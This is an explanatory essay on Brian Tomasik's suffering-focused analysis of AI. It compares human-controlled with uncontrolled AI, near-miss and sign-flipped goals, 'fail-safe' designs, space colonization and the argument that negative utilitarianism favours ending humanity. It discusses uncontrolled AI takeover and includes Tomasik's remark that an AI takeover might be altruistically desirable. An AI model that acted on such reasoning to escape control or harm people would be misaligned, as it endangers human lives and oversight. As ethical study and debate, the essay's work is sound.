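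The largest entry unique to human-inspired AI is for simulations that people value for their own sake. These might include video games with conscious monsters, or a simulated party where a spider on the ceiling is eating insects. Tomasik doesn't expect most such simulations to contain intense suffering, but humans might run enormous numbers of them. He gives sadists a separate entry because he thinks humans are both more empathetic and more sadistic than most AIs would be. The +50 is for discoveries nobody can imagine yet, though he warns that humans might also respond to some discoveries by creating more animal-like minds.

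The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes between incidental s-risks, which are side effects of pursuing other goals, agential s-risks, which involve intentional harm, and natural s-risks, which occur without anyone's intervention. Tomasik assigns 278.2 units of suffering to human-inspired AI, of which sadism accounts for only 15, or about 5%. Nearly all the rest is incidental. By his estimates, whether people are cruel matters much less than whether they care about minds they create for some other purpose.

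### Testing the totals

Tomasik's estimates total 18.2 units less suffering for uncontrolled AI than for human-inspired AI. Eight of the twelve entries are larger in magnitude than that gap, so a modest change to one of them can reverse the ranking. For example, changing the entry for simulations humans value from −100 to −80 would make the human-inspired total −208.2, slightly better than the uncontrolled one. Tomasik says that the analysis has "huge error bars" and that considerations he hasn't mentioned might dominate it.

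Later in the essay, he writes that a first-guess calculation may tip in favor of human-inspired AI, but his own numbers give the opposite result. The Center on Long-Term Risk's version of the essay, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014, last updated January 2019), contains the same numbers, so the discrepancy remains. He may have changed an entry without updating the remark, or been thinking of something outside the lists.

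The uncontrolled total also depends on whether the AI is a maximizer, which aims for as much of something as possible, or a minimizer, which aims for as little as possible. An AI built to eliminate cancer, for example, would prefer a smaller multiverse because it would contain less cancer. For such an AI, Tomasik would replace the −100 for new universes with perhaps +50, assuming that expanding the multiverse is twice as easy as shrinking it. The uncontrolled total then becomes −60, about a quarter of the human-inspired one.

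He guesses that minimizers are less common than maximizers, and he thinks a sophisticated AI would plausibly have goals of both kinds. Still, if one in ten uncontrolled AIs were a minimizer, the average would be −195 and the gap would grow to 33.2. A single total for "uncontrolled AI" hides most of the variation in how much suffering could result. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) argues more generally that futures without humans could differ tremendously in how much suffering they contain.

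### What happiness would change

Neither list includes happiness. A classical utilitarian who accepted Tomasik's other numbers would prefer human-inspired AI if it created over 18.2 more units of happiness than uncontrolled AI, measured in the same units as the suffering. That condition seems easy to meet, because people would run many of their simulations to create good experiences, while a paperclip maximizer would have no such reason to create happy minds. The simulations that Tomasik counts as −100 could be a classical utilitarian's main reason for wanting humans to control AI.

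For a negative-leaning utilitarian who gives suffering a weight of 1,000,000, the difference in happiness would have to exceed 18.2 million units. On a pure negative utilitarian view, no difference in happiness would be enough, and the same is true on a lexical-threshold view if human control would bring more extreme suffering. Tomasik does give happiness some influence. He pictures his conflicting values as a parliament in which negative utilitarianism focused on extreme suffering has 90% of the altruistic seats, and happiness shares the other 10% with love, knowledge, friendship and other things that agents care about.

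Which future contains more suffering is therefore a separate question from which future is better. In *My beliefs, updated*, Stafforini gives a 5% probability that human control would lead to less expected suffering, though he was answering a slightly different question, about what he would believe after another ten years of thought. An older comparison in his *My beliefs* lists his 5% alongside 65%, which appears to be Tomasik's estimate at the time. If so, Tomasik has since moved closer to even odds, although the two versions of the question differ.

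Tomasik's ethics also creates a problem for his lists, which measure mild and extreme suffering in the same units. On a threshold view, one torture victim in an experiment should matter more than any number of slightly stressed robots. Two futures with the same total suffering could then differ greatly in badness, and sorting the entries by intensity might change the ranking.

### When an AI's values are almost human

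The estimates leave out the possibility of a near miss, in which humans get an AI's goals almost right. Suppose its designers want to fill the cosmos with simulated human lives, but the AI skimps on detail to save computing power. The imperfectly simulated people might suffer from mental disorders, or go crazy in environments that are alien to them. An AI with random goals would hardly ever cause a near miss, because it would have no reason to aim for human-like lives. If humans were still in control, they should notice the problem and fix it. Tomasik concludes that the risk may be highest when safety research is good enough to bring an AI's goals close to human values but too weak to keep humans in control.

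He has since developed the idea with a more extreme example, in which an AI contains a perfect representation *V* of what humans value, but an error flips its sign, so the AI maximizes −*V*. It would aim for the worst possible outcome, and the more precisely humans had specified their values, the worse that outcome would be. Tomasik hopes the example is unrealistic, since engineers could use error-correcting memory, sanity checks and independent teams. But people do make errors of this kind. During the 2016 US presidential race, an aide on Hillary Clinton's campaign described a fraudulent email as "legitimate" when he meant to type "illegitimate". His mistake helped hackers get into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

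If an error flipped the sign of an AI's goal, the AI would maximize what it was meant to minimize, or the reverse. This risk is worse for people who want to minimize suffering than for people who want to maximize something rare. Suppose the future will by default contain one millionth of the suffering it could contain. Giving an AI a concern for suffering could prevent at most that millionth, while a flipped sign would produce the full amount. On this simple calculation, the concern does more harm than good on average if the chance of a flip is above one in a million. Tomasik has no settled view on whether this conclusion holds once everything else is considered.

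He compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve, which shows tax revenue rising and then falling as the tax rate increases. The risk is close to zero with no alignment research, peaks with some research, and falls to zero with perfect research. Whether more research raises or lowers the risk depends on which side of the peak the world is on.

Someone could therefore prefer controlled AI and still have doubts about a particular increase in safety work. Suppose, for illustration, that compared with an AI with random goals, a controlled AI is 20 units better and a near miss is 1,000 units worse. Safety work then reduces expected suffering only if it raises the chance of successful control by more than 50 percentage points for every percentage point it adds to the chance of a near miss.

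However, near misses might not be the worst case overall. Tomasik argues that an almost-aligned AI might know enough about human values to avoid the most extreme agony, while a paperclip maximizer would simulate animals being eaten alive if doing so taught it something useful. An almost-aligned AI might also misunderstand sentience and create less of it. Near misses would also matter less if most failed attempts at alignment produced goals as alien as maximizing paperclips. The argument for worrying about near misses is strongest for errors like the flipped sign, where the AI would be trying to cause harm. Tomasik has no firm opinion on whether such errors are likely enough to make near misses the greatest danger.

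*Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) treats near misses as a separate category from controlled AI that turns out badly and uncontrolled AI. It mainly proposes identifying the worst futures and avoiding them, since this might be much easier than getting everything right.

### Superintelligence as a possible cure

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, discuss s-risks that a superintelligent AI might prevent as well as ones it might cause. The causes overlap with Tomasik's. For example, an AI might create helpers that have negative emotions and hardly any positive ones, or run conscious simulations of people to study human psychology. Judging what a superintelligence might prevent requires considering what would happen without it. Tomasik's lists don't cover such a future, but if it would also contain astronomical suffering, either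 human-controlled or uncontrolled AI might be an improvement.

Sotala and Gloor expect some ordinary AI safety work to also reduce s-risks, and they suggest that other safeguards could target s-risks specifically. This view is more encouraging than the near-miss argument but compatible with it, because some safety work could make near misses more likely while other work prevents them.

*The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that aligning powerful AI with current human values could amplify society's moral blind spots and lock them in. This harm would come from getting human values right, whereas in a near miss the AI gets them slightly wrong. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, similarly hold that AI development should avoid both creating unaligned AI that threatens humanity and mistreating AI systems that deserve moral consideration. Tomasik's −30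 for suffering subroutines is a guess at how bad such mistreatment could be when humans have avoided creating unaligned AI.

### Why the case is firmer for brain emulations

A brain emulation is a detailed copy of a brain that runs on a computer. Tomasik is more confident that suffering reducers should support work on making emulations safe, because people already know roughly what such minds would want. Emulations would have both minimizing and maximizing goals, would usually want to colonize space and might keep some human sympathies. This mostly rules out a pure minimizer or an AI that stays on Earth, the two possibilities that could make an uncontrolled AI much less bad. Emulations might also survive pandemics and nuclear wars that would kill biological humans, so human extinction would be less likely to stop the spread of suffering.

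He therefore expects an arms race among emulations to cause more suffering than a slower transition in which altruists have more influence, even if they don't give suffering special priority. If careless emulation projects were also more likely to produce uncontrolled AI, it would again be unclear which path leads to more suffering. He doesn't think they would be, because even unfriendly emulations would be extremely intelligent and would want to keep their own AIs under control. The main exception is that a more cooperative world of emulations would face less pressure to race, and so might produce fewer uncontrolled AIs.

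The near-miss argument gives less reason to hold back on safety work for emulations than for AI built from scratch, even though a flawed copy of a human brain is the kind of mind that could go crazy. Early research on AI built from scratch could turn harmless alien goals into almost human ones, whereas emulations are close to human minds from the start.

Tomasik also compares "mathematical" AI, which has explicitly specified goals, with "neuromorphic" AI, which is modeled on the brain. He thinks the best and worst outcomes are both more extreme with mathematical AI. People who think the future would be worthless unless an AI preserved exactly the right goals might prefer the mathematical kind, but Tomasik probably cares more about avoiding terrible outcomes than about preserving goals. At a 2011 Singularity Summit workshop, participants gave both approaches the same 14% chance of a good outcome.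 Tomasik could not choose between them on that figure alone, because it doesn't measure how much suffering the other outcomes would involve.

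## What Tomasik recommends on AI research and space colonization

Tomasik is very unsure whether human control of AI would reduce suffering, so he doesn't make controllable AI his first priority. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, he gives each of eight kinds of AI work a score out of 10, as a rough guess at its value to people who want to reduce suffering. In his list, "value loading" means giving an AI the values its designers intend, and a "takeoff" is AI's rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

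| Project | Score | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on whether controlled or uncontrolled AI means more suffering | 10 | People should know the answer before pushing far in either direction | None |
| Suffering-focused AI safety | 10 | Almost nobody else works on it | People with other values may reject the designs |
| AI control and value loading | 4 | Controlled AI seems more likely good than bad, and few people work on it | It might increase suffering, and others will probably fund it heavily |
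| Dynamics of an AI takeoff | 3 | Existing scenarios neglect economics and politics | The subject is broad and progress is hard to steer |
| Cooperation on AI values | 2 | Armies and companies have less reason than altruists to promote it | It is very hard to achieve |
| Safer brain emulation | 2 | It more clearly reduces suffering than AI safety does | AI built from scratch may come first |
| Influencing the values of those likely to control AI | 2 | It could make AI development more compassionate | It is less cooperative |
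| Promoting a single dominant power | 1 | It could prevent conflicts that cause cosmic damage | Speeding up the leading project might worsen an arms race |

The research at the top could be very valuable because the answer is so uncertain. Suppose that control has a 52% chance, Tomasik's figure, of lowering future suffering by 1 unit and would otherwise raise it by 1 unit. Achieving control without knowing which is true would prevent 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 units on average. Someone who could find out first, and went ahead only if control was beneficial, would prevent an average of 0.52 units, or 13 times as much. This assumes that research can settle the question. Tomasik allowed 5 to 10 years for it, but his 52% estimate is barely better than a coin flip, so he should have listed the chance of never getting a usable answer as a drawback.

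Tomasik gives influencing the values of AI developers a score of only 2 because he sees it as pushing for what he wants instead of what everyone wants. He also gives a 2 to promoting a cooperative alternative, such as coherent extrapolated volition, the idea of giving an AI the values people would hold if they knew more and had reflected longer. He thinks individuals and groups will push their own agendas instead, and he worries that promoting the ideal could mislead people into thinking it is likely, which might make them too optimistic about controlled AI.

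Brain emulation also scores low, even though he is more confident that making it safe would reduce suffering. Giving emulations good values might require little more than uploading people who already have them. Emulation also depends on fairly predictable engineering, so he sees less need to prepare for a sudden breakthrough.

Tomasik would spend most of his own effort on questions specific to suffering, and direct money to general AI safety when good opportunities arise. He reasons that several times as many brilliant altruists were already working on AI safety as on far-future suffering.

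### AI designs that fail safely

Suffering-focused safety includes designing AIs that would spread less suffering even if humans lost control of them. Tomasik calls this making an AI "fail safe". He suggests that engineers could inhibit an AI from colonizing space. They could also give it a minimizing goal, which makes it less likely to create new universes, or a simple goal, which might require fewer suffering subroutines.

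They could also choose a goal that takes many resources to pursue. An AI designed to make as many paperclips as possible makes fewer of them whenever it uses a planet for research. An AI designed to put at least one paperclip on every planet can do so with few resources and use the rest to check that it has succeeded, perhaps by running many complex minds. But the first AI might create new universes to hold more paperclips, while the second might favor a smaller multiverse with fewer planets to supply. Tomasik does not say which would be safer overall. He suggests that an AI might cause little suffering if it were instructed to shut down its plans for space once it was 70% sure it had made one paperclip.

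Tomasik admits a serious difficulty with keeping an AI out of space, because anyone able to do this could probably have controlled the AI altogether. The problem is worse if he is right that almost any goal gives an advanced AI a reason to colonize space, at least to build supercomputers and learn more. Even an AI that cared only about pressing its own reward button might expand to protect itself from aliens.

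The difficulty is smaller for designs that change an AI's goals, because engineers could set those goals even if they later lost control of the AI. But a sign error could make the AI maximize what it was meant to minimize. Tomasik also expects opposition. He guesses that most AI scientists would want an AI that killed humanity to at least fill space with life and complexity, which is close to the outcome he most wants to avoid.

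The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends research on AI designs that are less prone to destructive conflict or near misses. This is a more modest aim than keeping an uncontrolled AI on Earth. The center favors this targeted work partly because it may affect fewer other features of the future, and so have fewer ways to backfire.

### Why he expects space colonization to increase suffering

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) puts the probability that colonizing space would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%. In 2013 he gave the same figure and wrote that, if he had to choose right then, he would press a button to stop post-humans from colonizing the galaxy.

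He reaches this figure by looking for ways colonization could reduce suffering and finding that most have a counterpart that could increase it. David Pearce, for example, has proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve wild-animal suffering on other planets. Tomasik replies that nobody has found any such animals, and that alien life might be mostly bacteria and plants. Humans, however, could spread animals already known to suffer.

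Some people want to spread life. Tomasik (2014), in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, discusses Michael Mautner, who wants to maximize the amount of living matter over time, measured in kilogram-years. Claudius Gros's Genesis Project would send life to other planets. Tomasik objects that Darwinian ecosystems are full of predation, disease and early death. But he expects most spacefaring life to be digital, so simulated wildlife concerns him more in the long run.

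Tomasik would expect colonization to increase suffering even if every planet had suffering animals and humans rescued them all. Life on a planet's surface uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy. Colonizers who captured more of it could run vastly more minds, and total suffering would rise unless very few of those minds suffered.

The argument is less clear if aliens would otherwise colonize the same region. Tomasik supposes that colonization by aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering, while colonization guided by human values would cause 0.5. He then assumes a 50% chance that human values lose control, making Earth's colonization as bad as colonization by aliens. The expected suffering from Earth's colonization is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Colonizing first therefore reduces expected suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 75%, which he finds hard to believe.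 The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers, which he gives as a main reason for his uncertainty.

The 70% forecast covers only suffering, and Tomasik notes that colonization would plausibly increase happiness too. A classical utilitarian could accept the forecast and still want humanity to spread. It leads Tomasik to an uncomfortable preference for AI safety over work on preventing engineered pandemics or nanotechnology disasters. An uncontrolled AI would probably colonize space, whereas a pandemic that killed everyone would not spread suffering.

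### Why he advises against fighting colonization

Despite this forecast, Tomasik advises suffering reducers to let others pursue space colonization in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering. He thinks someone will keep developing the technology regardless of what suffering reducers do, and that the people who develop it will eventually hold most of the world's power. Opposing them has a tiny chance of succeeding completely, while compromise has a better chance of succeeding partially. Suppose, for illustration, that opposition has a 1% chance of preventing all the suffering from colonization, and compromise has a 50% chance of preventing a tenth of it. Compromise then prevents 5% of the suffering on average, five times as much as opposition.

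Tomasik compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides do better by cooperating but each is tempted to exploit the other. In tournaments organized by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, the most successful strategies were never the first to defect. Tomasik therefore wants suffering reducers to start by cooperating, and to withdraw temporarily only if the other side ignores their concerns. For example, the two sides might cancel opposing donations and fund something they both support.

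The comparison has limits, because players in Axelrod's tournaments could punish each other, and a small group of suffering reducers has little power to punish governments or space companies. They can mainly offer research and goodwill. Tomasik's concern about reputation applies to them better. He fears that suffering reducers could become a despised group, much as the Unabomber has tarnished critics of technology, and that people would then distrust a cause that nearly everyone partly shares. Tomasik resisted the idea of cooperating at first, and he credits Carl Shulman with persuading him.

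Cooperation also lets suffering reducers influence what happens if colonization goes ahead. They could argue against spreading wildlife or running painful simulations, and encourage a more reflective and tolerant society. Tomasik considers this influence more valuable than trying to affect whether humanity colonizes space.

### Whether his ethics favors ending all life

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart argued that negative utilitarianism would require destroying humanity. He was responding to Karl Popper, who had urged people to reduce suffering instead of promoting happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Everyone would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so a ruler who wanted only to minimize suffering would have a duty to use the weapon.

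Tomasik can't avoid the objection by leaving open which kind of negative utilitarian he is, because he thinks all three kinds would judge humanity's expected future to be bad. Classical utilitarianism has a similar problem if the ruler could replace everyone with happier beings. But a classical utilitarian who expects a happy future has a strong reason to preserve humanity. Henry Sidgwick thought it would be the greatest conceivable crime for everyone to refuse to have children.

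People can also favor a world without humans and still condemn killing people. David Benatar, who thinks coming into existence is always a harm, would accept extinction only if people chose to stop having children. Knutsson has called an empty world the best possible one, though he would not call it good.

Extinction caused by a superintelligent AI would be bad for the people it killed, and it would not leave an empty world if the AI then created digital minds. Tomasik writes that if an AI takeover were still desirable on altruistic grounds, it would be better if more people agreed, though he expects that hardly anyone ever would.

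In "The Horror of Suffering", in Essays on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik says suffering reducers should compromise with people who feel differently, because radical changes would almost certainly fail and might discredit the cause. He thinks people who fight fanatically for fringe views generally make things worse. He says suffering reducers should try to persuade others before acting, and generally shouldn't advocate anything that most smart people still consider evil after fully understanding the arguments.

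The arguments from compromise and from the harm done by fanatics are strategic, so they don't apply in Smart's thought experiment, where the weapon cannot fail and nobody would survive to retaliate or think less of suffering reducers. Tomasik also says he feels some pull toward respecting other people's considered moral views, apart from any benefits of compromise. He points out that a psychopath may see nothing wrong with a ghastly act, and that someone whose conclusions horrify almost everyone else may be in a similar position.

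His uncertainty about death gives him another moral reason not to use the weapon. Tomasik does not fear death for its own sake and finds it hard to understand why others do. But he concedes that his psychology may be unusual, and that many people might still want to live after careful reflection. Killing them would override a value he may have failed to appreciate.

These moral grounds give some reason not to use the weapon, but they don't amount to a prohibition. Tomasik accepts exceptions, such as a world full of passionate Nazis, and as a moral anti-realist he doesn't treat widespread agreement as evidence of a moral truth. He calls an act "wrong" if further reflection would plausibly motivate a person not to do it, so someone who still wanted to use the weapon after long reflection would have little reason not to. A person who believes that killing people violates their rights has a firmer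 answer to Smart.

In practice, the strategic grounds matter more, because any real attempt to end humanity would be much more likely to damage civilization than to destroy it. In 2013 Tomasik roughly calculated how preventing nuclear war affects future suffering. He guessed a 0.4% chance that nuclear war would permanently halt technology and a 16% chance that it would do great harm without halting it. He gave colonization an average value of −0.4 and a probability of 20%, and guessed that avoiding nuclear destruction would make the future 5% less barbaric.

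On these numbers, preventing nuclear war does 0.4 × 0.004 = 0.0016 units of harm by allowing colonization, and 0.16 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0016 units of benefit by making colonization more humane. Tomasik admitted that he had rigged the numbers to cancel out. He also applied the 20% chance of colonization only to the benefit. Applying it to both reduces the harm to 0.00032 and leaves a net benefit of 0.00128. In March 2013, however, he wrote that he had become less convinced by the argument and more worried that efforts to prevent extinction were increasing suffering.

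### How the advice has aged

Tomasik developed his AI recommendations in the mid-2010s, when he expected progress to be slow. His median estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was about 2105, some 90 years away, and he said he would be surprised to see it within 50 years. In one of his hypothetical scenarios, digital assistants could not do most tasks as well as a human personal assistant until 2065. By 2026, AI systems could already do much of that work, and leading companies were planning for AI that could, within years, carry out its own research.

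Tomasik warned that such estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and perhaps by a factor of four. Dividing the 90 years by four moves the date to about 2037, so human-level AI in the next few years would still fall outside that range.

Faster AI progress changes some of his scores more than others. Safer brain emulation now deserves a lower score, since AI built from scratch is far ahead. The effect on AI control is mixed. Tomasik thought early safety work would be most valuable if AI arrived sooner than expected, but he also predicted that the field would attract heavy investment, which reduces the value of each additional researcher. Finding out whether control would reduce suffering is now more urgent, though there may be less time to act on the answer.

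His advice about AI companies has aged worse. He thought it was probably naive to try to influence companies such as DeepMind to shape an AI that would one day take over the world, because he saw each company as a small part of a very long process. He also thought slower AI progress would probably be beneficial, but he advised against lobbying for limits on research, at least in the short term. This was because he wanted developers as allies and believed that no project was likely to produce anything dangerous within a decade or two. Developers are still needed as allies, but the expectation of a long wait no longer supports his advice.

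Tomasik suggested that developers might eventually want government restrictions themselves. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Congress in 2023 to license powerful AI systems. Tomasik doubted that governments could fully control AI development even with developers' support. He also feared that alarming military leaders could start an arms race and multiply funding for unsafe AI by 10 or even 100.

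### Current work on suffering and AI governance

Other suffering-focused writers now give government policy a larger role. *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* proposes a field that would study how institutions, policies and norms could keep AI from increasing suffering, and notes that AI could also help reduce it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should suffering reducers focus on AI* presents the argument that people should use technical safety or governance to steer AI away from the worst outcomes while they still can.

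Jonathan Leighton and David Veldran take up the same concern in *The moral blind spot in AI governance* (July 2026). They divide the risks into human misuse of AI, uncontrolled AI with misaligned goals, and uncontrolled AI that has adopted flawed human values. This last kind of AI might expand factory farming or wild-animal suffering because the people it learned from saw nothing wrong with either. Tomasik's division between controlled and uncontrolled AI makes this possibility easy to miss, because an uncontrolled AI can still share human values.

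Leighton and Veldran want governments and developers to assess how AI systems affect suffering, keep those systems under responsible human control and cooperate internationally. They are more confident about human control than Tomasik, who rated work on it 4 out of 10. In *Governing to prevent the worst suffering*, Leighton makes a broader case for putting suffering prevention at the center of government, with examples from dying patients denied morphine to autonomous weapons. He and Veldran do not treat a world without sentient life as a solution, and they list the "benevolent" elimination of such life among the dangers of misaligned AI.
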